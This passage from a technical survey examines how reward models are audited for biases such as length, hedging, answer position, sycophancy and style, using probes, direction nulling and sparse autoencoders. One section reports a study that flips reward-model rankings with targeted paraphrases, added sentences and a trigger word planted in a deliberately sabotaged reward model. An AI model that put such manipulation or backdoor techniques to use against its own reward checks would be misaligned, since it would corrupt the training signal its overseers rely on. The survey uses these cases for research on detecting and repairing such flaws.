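A drop in performance after nulling can also mislead, though it seems like better evidence of use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to rely on it. Then they repeatedly fitted a probe for the concept and nulled it. One classifier judged whether two sentences from MNLI contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". If negation and contradiction were correlated at all in the probe's data, nulling eventually reduced the classifier to guessing, even though it had never relied on negation.

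The cause is a slanted probe like (0.6, 0.8). Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a trained probe puts weight on correlated task features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A difference of means has the same weakness because any feature whose average differs between the two sets of examples becomes part of the direction. Closely matched examples reduce the problem, and so does removing one direction instead of dozens. Kumar and colleagues also recommend removing the concept from a model known to ignore it and confirming that nothing changes, a check that could be used on reward models too.

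### Five reward models and their length bias

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied probing and nulling to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One of these is built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the other two are built on Qwen3 with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI, also built on Llama 3.1. The fifth is an older and much weaker model from 2023, built on DeBERTa. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the last layer, just before the reward head, and fitted probes to these contrasts:

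| Concept | Examples with it | Examples without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A verbose correct solution to a maths problem | A concise correct solution |
| Hedging | An answer that opens with "I'm not entirely sure" | The same answer stated directly |
| Position | The correct option at one place in a list | The correct option at another place |
| Agreement | An answer that matches the user's suggestion | A different answer |

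To test for length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be more verbose, which increased the average length from 171 words to 477. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. A reward model without length bias should do this equally often for concise and verbose solutions.

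| Reward model | Concise: before / after nulling | Verbose: before / after nulling |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell right from wrong when the solutions had similar lengths. Its 83.7% on verbose solutions came from favouring long text, so the drop to 46.6% corrects a bias, even though it looks like a loss of accuracy. The four newer models instead penalise verbosity, and often score a shorter wrong solution above a longer correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers curated to discourage verbosity. Nulling narrowed AllenAI's gap from 25 points to about 6, but made no significant difference to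 Skywork-Llama.

The verbose solutions are single rewrites, and Reber and colleagues showed that a single rewrite can change much more than the intended feature. The direction may therefore include the rewriter's style, or mistakes it introduced, along with length. Still, the direction transferred to other data. Removing it reduced the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa model from 0.611 to 0.067 on RewardBench 2.

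In the newer models, the same correlation rose slightly after nulling, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI. Fein and colleagues expected this, because nulling undoes a penalty on long answers. But the correlation was already positive before nulling, even though these models had penalised verbosity on maths. Perhaps the longer answers in RewardBench 2 are better, or the models score longer answers higher on some kinds of prompt and lower on others. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

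Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after length nulling. Fein and colleagues tested whether nulling lowered accuracy by less than five points and found that it did, but five points is roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. AllenAI's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%.

They also tried best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates many answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, nulling reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, measured within each problem. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but practically all of this came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the researchers fitted new probes on other prompts from the same set. The correlation again shrank, from 0.10 to 0.04,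 and a standard measure of answer quality that adjusts for length improved for four of the five models. It got worse for AllenAI.

A rival method, which subtracts the overall relation between length and reward, did worse here because it didn't reduce the correlation within prompts, the only one that matters for choosing between answers to the same prompt. That correlation averaged 0.116 after the correction, slightly more than before, even though the correlation across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled together fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

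### Hedged answers and stated confidence

For hedging, Fein and colleagues first wrote down how the scores ought to be ordered. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the addition of an expression of uncertainty. Then

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A right answer should lose a little by being hedged, and a wrong answer should gain a little.

All five models violated this ordering. When the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one was not, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After nulling, the drop was under two points for every model, and two models did slightly better with the hedge than without.

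The averages conceal a trade-off, which is visible in the results for Skywork-Llama on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Comparison | Before nulling | After nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| Direct correct answer beats hedged correct answer, on questions the model gets right | 99.7% | 65.4% |
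| The same, on questions the model gets wrong | 98.6% | 33.7% |

The target ordering requires all four figures to be high. Nulling improved the first two and worsened the other two. Fein and colleagues defend the result by pointing to the difference between the last two rows. Before nulling, the model favoured the direct answer almost regardless of whether it could answer the question. Afterwards, it usually favoured the direct answer when it could answer the question and the hedged one when it couldn't. That is arguably more useful than the target ordering, but it is a different goal.

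To test the hedging probe outside the question sets used to build it, the researchers found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where nulling the probe's direction changed which answer a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed. The answers preferred after nulling averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before, so the direction was still related to uncertainty in these cases.

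In a related test, researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They recorded which label earned the highest score and correlated it with whether the reward model could answer the question. A higher correlation means better calibration. They then removed the directions for the three labels from the hidden activations at several strengths.

| Reward model | No nulling | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
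|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but severely worsened that of the two Llama-based models. In those two, the removed directions evidently encoded both an unjustified bias toward high confidence and real information about whether the model could answer. Removing half the component worked better, but a developer can find the right strength only by checking against questions with known answers, and so would have no way to choose between half and complete removal for options that nobody can judge.

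### The position of the right answer

The position test measured how much accuracy varied as the correct option moved around a list. All five models were sensitive to position. On multiple-choice GSM8K problems, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Nulling reduced this to 4.3. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first.

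Nulling helped the newer models much less. Skywork-Llama's standard deviation on the same problems was 7.6 points before nulling and 7.7 after. Moving the correct option had already shown that the score depended on position, but an inspector who looked only at the effect of nulling would class position as present but unused, as in the second row of the worked example. Position must have affected the score through directions that the probes missed, so when nulling has no effect, a behavioural test is also needed.

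### Why sycophancy resisted removal

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a claim because the user made it. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The rate at which models endorsed the wrong answer ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa, with AllenAI at 58%.

They then removed the agreement direction. The table shows the results on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. Agreement is "harmful" when the model endorses a wrong suggestion on a question it could otherwise get right, and "helpful" when it endorses a correct suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

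| Reward model | Harmful agreement: before / after | Helpful agreement: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% / 64.6% | 41.2% / 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% / 30.2% | 65.9% / 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% / 16.0% | 57.0% / 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% / 52.4% | 78.0% / 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% / 17.7% | 35.9% / 16.0% |

Nulling reduced harmful agreement, but it also reduced helpful agreement, usually by more. On GSM8K, however, AllenAI's harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is entangled with useful signals.

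The loss of helpful agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the network stores agreement and correctness together. Helpful agreement is measured on questions the model gets wrong without help, so any repair that makes it ignore the user's opinion will leave it wrong on them. This trade-off would appear even if the network stored agreement and correctness in perfectly separate directions. Like length, a user's suggestion is real evidence when the model is unsure, and subtracting one fixed direction can't make the suggestion's weight depend on how sure the model is.

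With the direction nulled, AllenAI still endorsed the user's wrong suggestion in over half the BigBench cases, although it could answer all of those questions on its own. The suggestion must have influenced the model through something other than that direction.

In a second, more direct test of the activations, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These classifiers scored between 0.491 and 0.771. Similar classifiers for length scored between 0.837 and 1.000, but fell to between 0.509 and 0.770 after the researchers removed a single direction.

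If a reward model has a linear head, the head takes the same activations as input as the classifier does. If no linear classifier can separate the two kinds of agreement in those activations, adjusting the head's weights will not make the model reward one and penalise the other. The highest value, 0.771 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, leaves some room for improvement in that model, though.

### Sensitivity to a model's style

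Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. For each of ten language models $m$, they computed how probable the model found an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, adjusted for the answer's length in bytes, and compared this with the median of the other nine:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median}_{k \ne m}\, s_k$$

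A high $\Delta s_m$ means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. The comparison matters because some text is predictable to any language model.

Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward was weak on average, with a mean size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model, but some individual correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37), and Skywork-Llama gave lower scores to text typical of Llama-2-7B (−0.21).

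Fein and colleagues describe this as contamination of the reward by style, but the correlations could also reflect answer quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is newer than Llama-2-7B and probably writes better answers, so text that resembles its output may deserve a higher score. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, whose scores can differ by arbitrary constants, and this may distort the result. Rewriting the same answer in two models' styles and comparing the scores would be a stronger test.

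They class style with sycophancy as a bias that a simple linear correction can't fix, but the evidence for style is weaker. Classifiers detected style with an AUC of 0.659 to 0.850, and removing one direction reduced this to between 0.534 and 0.621. The pattern was fairly similar for length in DeBERTa, where the AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.608, yet nulling corrected that bias well.

### What a failed removal proves

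When nulling fails, removing one direction at one layer has not separated the cue from the information the score depends on. The network may still be able to separate them, because the failure may come from the examples, the layer or the number of directions.

The examples for the agreement probe contrasted agreement with disagreement, but not agreement with a wrong user and agreement with a correct one, so they gave no basis for finding a direction specific to sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested a similar direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Steering the model away from agreement along this direction cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct regions of the activations, even though steering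 along this direction couldn't reduce one without reducing the other. The regions may differ partly because of subject matter, since most of the sycophantic items were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, while the items in the other group were facts.

How much the directions for two concepts differ can also depend on the layer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, fitted separate directions for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones, using questions that the language model could answer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, which is nearly a right angle, and from layer 30 it partly recovered. Steering along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points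 on average across layers and had little effect on true agreement.

These are chat models, and training on ratings may rearrange what a reward model inherits from its base model. Still, Fein and colleagues probed only the last layer, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two directions partly realigned. Intervening in the middle layers might therefore work, even though the intervention by Fein and colleagues failed. It would no longer be equivalent to changing the head, because the later layers would recompute their activations from the altered ones.

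An earlier study of reward models, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), had a more encouraging result. It used a linear probe inside the reward model to identify signs of sycophancy and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. Optimising against the new reward made several open language models less sycophantic. A penalty pushes the policy away from the concept, whereas nulling stops the concept from affecting the score. The fall in sycophancy also doesn't show whether the models still agreed with users who were right, and those were the cases that nulling made worse.

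Removing a bias may also require removing more than one direction. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction for length from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a new classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.770. Removing more directions might eliminate the remaining length information, but it risks the gradual destruction that Kumar and colleagues observed. Directions for different cues can also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting length bias and those exploiting sycophancy occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's activations, and that a detector trained on one kind works on the other.

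Finally, the concept may not match any distinction the network makes. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that flattering praise had its own direction, nearly at right angles to those for both kinds of agreement, so a probe for "sycophancy" that mixed praise with agreement would average over separate mechanisms. As Belinkov notes, every probe requires someone to choose a concept and supply examples of it beforehand. A network trained on ratings may draw distinctions that nobody has thought to name.

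## Breaking activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's hidden activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The inspector works out what the features mean afterwards, rather than choosing a concept in advance as a probe requires. Movva and colleagues used a small sparse autoencoder to describe the differences between rated answers. Other researchers have fitted much larger ones to the activations inside reward models, where the inspector can also see each feature's weight in the score and switch features off.

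### How the dictionary comes about

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, give the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction belonging to feature $i$, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts the matrices and directions to minimise

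$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given text. Without the second term, the encoder could use thousands of features at once, and they would be no easier to read than the original activations. A popular variant called TopK drops this term and keeps only the $K$ largest feature activations.

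The method learns sparse features without using ratings. It favors features that help reconstruct activations common in the training text, so it may learn no feature for a distinction that rarely appears in that text, even if the distinction strongly affects the score.

Each feature starts out as a number in a list. To name it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

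### A score as a sum

If a linear head with weights $w$ and constant $b$ reads the activation directly, the score splits up as follows:

$$w^\top h + b = \underbrace{b + w^\top b_d}_{\text{constant}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + \underbrace{w^\top (h - \hat{h})}_{\text{error}}$$

Each feature contributes its activation times its weight, $w^\top d_i$. Here are two answers and three features, leaving out the constant.

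| Feature | Weight | Answer A: activation / points | Answer B: activation / points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | +1.5 | 2 / +3.0 | 1 / +1.5 |
| Bold text | +0.8 | 0 / 0 | 3 / +2.4 |
| Instructions for a crime | −2.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 3.9 |

B leads by 0.9 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 71% chance that a rater would choose it. Setting the bold-text feature to zero lowers B's score to 1.5 and gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. B therefore leads because of its bold text, even though A has more relevant facts.

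The third feature affects neither score, but its weight implies that an answer with an activation of 2 on that feature would lose 4 points, even if no one has rated such an answer. This prediction holds only if the feature responds to unfamiliar crimes as it does to familiar ones.

The error term is also a problem. If the reward model puts B ahead by 1.4 points but the features account for only 0.9, the other 0.5 comes from something the dictionary missed. If the autoencoder is at an earlier layer, the sum no longer applies. The inspector then has to change a feature and rerun the later layers, as in activation patching.

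### Building the autoencoder into the model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, got rid of the error term by making the reward model score the features themselves. Their design, SARM, takes two stages:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text.
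2. Throw away the decoder and all the later layers, attach a linear head to the feature activations, and train the head and the lower layers on human comparisons. The encoder stays frozen.

The score is then exactly the sum of activation × weight. This costs little accuracy, if any. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model of the same family. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. (Sparse features don't guarantee this transparency. Liu and colleagues feed 256 sparse directions into a small neural network, which is cheap to train, but its output is no longer a simple sum.)

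GPT-4o labeled SARM's features using passages from a separate benchmark, RM-Bench. The weights mostly look sensible. Features labeled as related to calculation or ethics have positive weights, and those labeled as related to insults or criminal advice have negative ones.

Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most associated with safe answers in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else. The answers were new to the model, but they were ordinary chatbot answers. Changing a feature's weight can only change the scores of answers that activate the feature, so the result mainly shows which answers those are. A feature that detected apologetic refusals would probably produce the same result, since Ravuru and Srivastava found that such refusals almost perfectly identify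 one side of the comparison in that safety subset.

A more basic worry is that the second stage has no reconstruction term, so nothing keeps a feature's meaning fixed while the lower layers change. If confident tone helps to predict the ratings, those layers could learn to activate an existing positive feature whenever an answer sounds confident. The score would still be a transparent sum of features, but those features would no longer match clear concepts.

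### Safety features and the ratings that taught them

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left the reward model's design alone. They trained two small reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to each. To find features related to safety, they gave each one a contrast score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

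Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activity over the chosen and the rejected answers, and $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the 32 highest-rated features were kept.

The main test used these features to pick training pairs. Shi and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much more safety-related activity the chosen answer had than the rejected one, swapped the winner and loser in the top few per cent, and trained a new reward model. If the features really track safety, the new model should get worse at safety and little else. These are the results for the smaller model on RewardBench:

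| Labels swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% selected by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The effect was specific, and the larger model showed the same pattern. The reverse test, removing the lowest-ranked pairs, gave smaller gains. Removing 4% raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing pairs at random moved the smaller model's safety score between 91.2 and 93.0 depending on the amount removed, so some of the improvement may be noise.

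Both tests concern the data, and they show that the features identify the pairs from which a model learns about safety. But the effect appears in newly trained models, so the tests don't establish how far the original model's scores rely on those features. Direct evidence of that reliance is much more limited. Multiplying the activation of one refusal-related feature by five raised the scores of the chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. RewardBench's prompts are again new but of a familiar kind.

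### Switching off formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of a known cue, Markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold text), from six finished reward models without retraining them. All six descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used autoencoders that others had trained on that base model. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one not, and chose the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with formatting. At scoring time, they set those ten features to zero, decoded the result and let the network continue.

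RM-Bench suits this experiment because it varies formatting and correctness separately. The correct answer is better formatted in Easy pairs, both answers are formatted the same way in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer is better formatted in Hard pairs. The averages below come from the accuracies Sun and colleagues report for each model. The six models include Tulu and Skywork, which is in the last row.

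| Reward model | Features removed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six | None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Average of six | Ten selected on the same model | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Tulu | None | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu | Ten selected on Tulu | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu | Ten selected on Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

This goes further than the SARM and SAFER tests, because the Hard pairs reverse the usual link between good formatting and good answers. Accuracy on them rose by 7.3 points on average, but most of the bias remained. A model that ignored formatting should be about equally accurate on all three kinds of pair, yet the gap between Easy and Hard only shrank from 42 points to just under 30. Removing more features, up to 50, brought the three accuracies closer together, so the models' preference for formatting must be spread over more than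 ten features.

The last row shows that models can share a feature but rely on it differently. The features selected on Skywork also exist in Tulu, but removing them lowered Tulu's score by ten points on Normal pairs, where formatting can't help with the choice. Evidently Tulu relied on some of them for something besides formatting.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary here, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That baseline is cruder than nulling because it subtracts the same amount from every answer, formatted or not, at successive layers. Skywork's accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy pairs and rose to 81.5% on Hard ones, so the subtraction seems to have reversed the bias instead of removing it. It is still unknown whether sparse features would beat careful nulling.

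The ready-made autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9, but much worse after that. Training on ratings probably changed the later layers most, so autoencoders taken from the base model are least reliable in the layers an inspector would most want to examine. Even in the early layers, reconstructing the activations changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. The main results don't include a condition that reconstructs the activations without removing any features, so it is unclear how much of the change in reward comes from removing the ten features.

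### When the labels cannot separate two features

In the toy model of benefit and confident tone, no amount of rated data could show which of the two the score depended on. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, set up nearly the same problem and used sparse features to solve it. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but all the nurses in the training data were women and all the professors were men, so the labels fit a gender classifier just as well as a profession classifier.

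On balanced biographies, the classifier got the profession right only a little over 60% of the time, and its predictions matched gender much more often. The researchers then found the sparse features that most affected its output, and a person reviewed them and deleted those that seemed to be about gender. This raised accuracy on profession to nearly 90% without new labels, and retraining the classifier without the deleted features raised it to about 93%. They call the method SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues later built an automated version of the task into SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing autoencoders.

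This is the most encouraging result for inspecting value models, because human judgement about the features replaced ratings that the data couldn't supply. But the conditions were favourable, because gender and profession are familiar concepts that people can recognise from a few examples, and the person judging the features knew which one was intended. Deciding whether a feature tracks benefit or only the appearance of benefit is harder, and a person who gets it wrong will delete the intended feature and keep the one that tracks appearance.

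### Names and hand tests

SHIFT depends on people understanding the features correctly, and the reward-model studies contain several feature descriptions that would mislead them. One feature in Sun and colleagues' study responds to the double asterisks around bold text, but its automatic description is about sections that highlight key attributes of items. Another responds to asterisks and underscores used for emphasis, but its description mentions data structures and Python. In both cases the language model described the subject of the passages and left out the punctuation they shared. Someone searching the descriptions for formatting would have found neither feature, although Christian and colleagues had already seen asterisks double the score of a one-word answer.

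SARM's feature names have similar problems. The feature named for ethical considerations also fires on a stock closing line that invites further questions. The features for "calculations and programming" and for "general advice" share one of their printed examples, a sentence about reusable code. In SAFER, a feature that GPT-4o described as promoting respect and avoiding harm is on the list of unsafe features because it was more active in rejected answers. One such answer was a refusal to explain a "backstab" in the video game Dark Souls. The feature may well respond to needless refusals, which would explain why it is on the list, but an inspector relying on the description would expect it to be more active in preferred answers.

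Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's for 500 random features. The ratings matched more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five. But people and GPT-4o saw the same passages, so they could easily make the same mistake.

A better way to check a feature's label is to write new text that fits the label but not the other explanations, or the reverse. For the "ethical considerations" feature, an inspector could take a wrong answer about the boiling point of water, add the closing line that invites questions, and see whether the feature fires and the score goes up. The inspector can then switch the feature off, with the line still in place, and see how much of the increase disappears. If the line adds 2 points and switching off the feature removes only 0.7, other features must account for the remaining 1.3. This often happens when an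 autoencoder splits one concept into several narrow features, such as one for the invitation and another for the full stop after it.

Developers can probably find conspicuous cues just as well without an autoencoder. They can read high-scoring answers, notice that many end by inviting questions, and test the idea by adding such a line to bad answers. Length, lists and apologies were all identified as cues without sparse features. The features are more useful for checking what else an edit changes. Deleting a closing line, for example, also removes its punctuation and shortens the answer, and the list of features that changed will show some of these side effects.

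A comparison in SAFER suggests that sparse features can also help reveal things that reading misses. When GPT-4o-mini read the pairs and scored them for safety, swapping the top 5% left the smaller model's safety score at 91.9. Swapping the pairs selected by sparse features left it at 71.8. But the reader in this comparison was a small language model with a fixed prompt. A fairer test would give two groups of people the same reward model, provide its sparse features to only one group, and count the cues each group found.

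### Features on altered and unfamiliar text

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines what happens to sparse features when the input is altered to fool the model. The study took pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly and altered the input until the ranking flipped, without changing which answer was better. It did this in three ways. The first used GPT-4o to paraphrase the text, targeting the most influential words. The second added a sentence, such as a warning on the good answer and an endorsement on the bad one. The third put a trigger word in the prompt of a reward model deliberately sabotaged during training.

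The first experiment trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from original ones. For paraphrases of safety conversations and a Skywork model built on Llama, the classifier was right 50.9% of the time with raw activations and 94.6% with sparse features. The sparse features are computed from the same raw activations, so they can't contain any extra information about a token. But the classifier received the raw activations as an average over the whole answer, which can hide a brief, strong signal. The encoder picked out features at each token before averaging, so such a signal can survive. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's prose, which wouldn't explain why the ranking flipped.

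The second experiment tested two interventions. One suppressed the sparse features that the alterations had made more active. The other left the network unchanged and added a correction to its score. This correction was a weighted sum of all the sparse features, and the researchers trained it on altered pairs with known right answers. The table gives results for a Skywork model built on Qwen3, with RewardBench 2 as a check on unrelated tasks.

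| Method | Paraphrase: rankings restored / RewardBench 2 | Added sentence: rankings restored / RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 83.0% | 0% / 83.0% |
| Steering raw activations | 28.6% / 82.9% | 40.8% / 16.9% |
| Suppressing sparse features | 44.0% / 59.6% | 60.5% / 57.9% |
| Learned correction | 33.3% / 83.0% | 95.2% / 82.6% |

Suppressing features repaired more rankings than steering the raw activations, but it lowered the model's performance by more than 20 points on tasks unrelated to the alterations. Features that had looked like signs of tampering were evidently also useful for those tasks. The learned correction avoided this damage, but it needs the right answers for the altered pairs, which nobody has for options that people can't judge. Neither method requires knowing what the features mean, so these results are better evidence about how to repair the model's rankings than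 about how to explain them.

Research outside reward modelling also gives reason for caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse features with ordinary probes across more than a hundred classification datasets. It tested conditions where sparse features ought to help most, including scarce data, noisy labels and test data that differed from the training data. The sparse features gave no consistent advantage, and they tended to do worse when the test data differed. This undercuts the hope that sparse features are closer to the network's real concepts and will therefore generalise better by themselves. They may still help a person inspect a network, which probe accuracy doesn't measure, and SHIFT worked because a person could read the features and discard some.

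The features a dictionary captures also depend on the text used to train it. In SAFER, an autoencoder trained only on general text was much worse at finding influential safety pairs than one trained further on the safety data. Swapping the 0.5% of pairs ranked highest lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 91.1 with the general autoencoder, and to 83.1 with the specialised one. The general autoencoder had apparently missed or blurred features that the specialised one represented well. Unrated options could cause the same problem, since by definition they differ from most of the text used to train dictionaries.

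An inspector can check how well the features cover unrated options without collecting any ratings, by running the autoencoder on those options and measuring how accurately it reconstructs their activations. A large error means the features miss much of what the network represents. A small error is less informative, because a feature can activate on an unfamiliar option for reasons that were absent from the passages used to name it.

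## Testing whether the findings predict behaviour on unfamiliar data

An inspector who understands how a value model produces its scores should be able to say in advance how it will treat options unlike those in the audit. The test has four steps:

1. Inspect the model on familiar data only.
2. Write down what the mechanism implies for one kind of unfamiliar data, including which options the model will get wrong.
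3. Run the model on that data.
4. Compare the prediction with one from a baseline that ignores the mechanism.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system with a gender bias, which might depend on gender directly or on profession as a stand-in. Repeating the analysis supports both explanations, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar data. Researchers can only learn whether a repair should target gender or profession by testing those predictions.

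The fourth step guards against predictions that anyone could have made without inspecting the model. Suppose a reward model ranks 85% of familiar pairs correctly, and an inspector finds that it relies on confident tone about as much as on correctness. The inspector predicts 50% accuracy on new pairs in which the wrong answer always sounds more confident. Someone who knew only the test accuracy would predict 85%, so a result of 55% would clearly favour the inspector's prediction.

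It is harder to predict which individual pairs the model will get wrong. The natural baseline is the model's own margin, since models make more mistakes on pairs they score almost equally. If the inspector's list of likely errors consists mostly of such pairs, knowing the mechanism has added nothing to the prediction.

### Checking whether a known algorithm is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They therefore predicted whether the model's answers were correct, not how a value model would score something. They used five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of an algorithm, along with an internal variable that the algorithm depends on.

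| Task | What the model has to do | Internal variable |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person in a sentence whose name isn't repeated | Whether that name comes first or second |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies within a range | Whether the price passes each of the two limits |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | The position of the chosen option |
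| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable still does its usual job when the prompt is unfamiliar:

1. Take familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Search its activations for a set of directions that carry the variable, meaning that copying the component along those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer as the algorithm says it should.
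2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and save its component along those directions.
3. Run the model on a familiar prompt, but put the saved component in place of the prompt's own.
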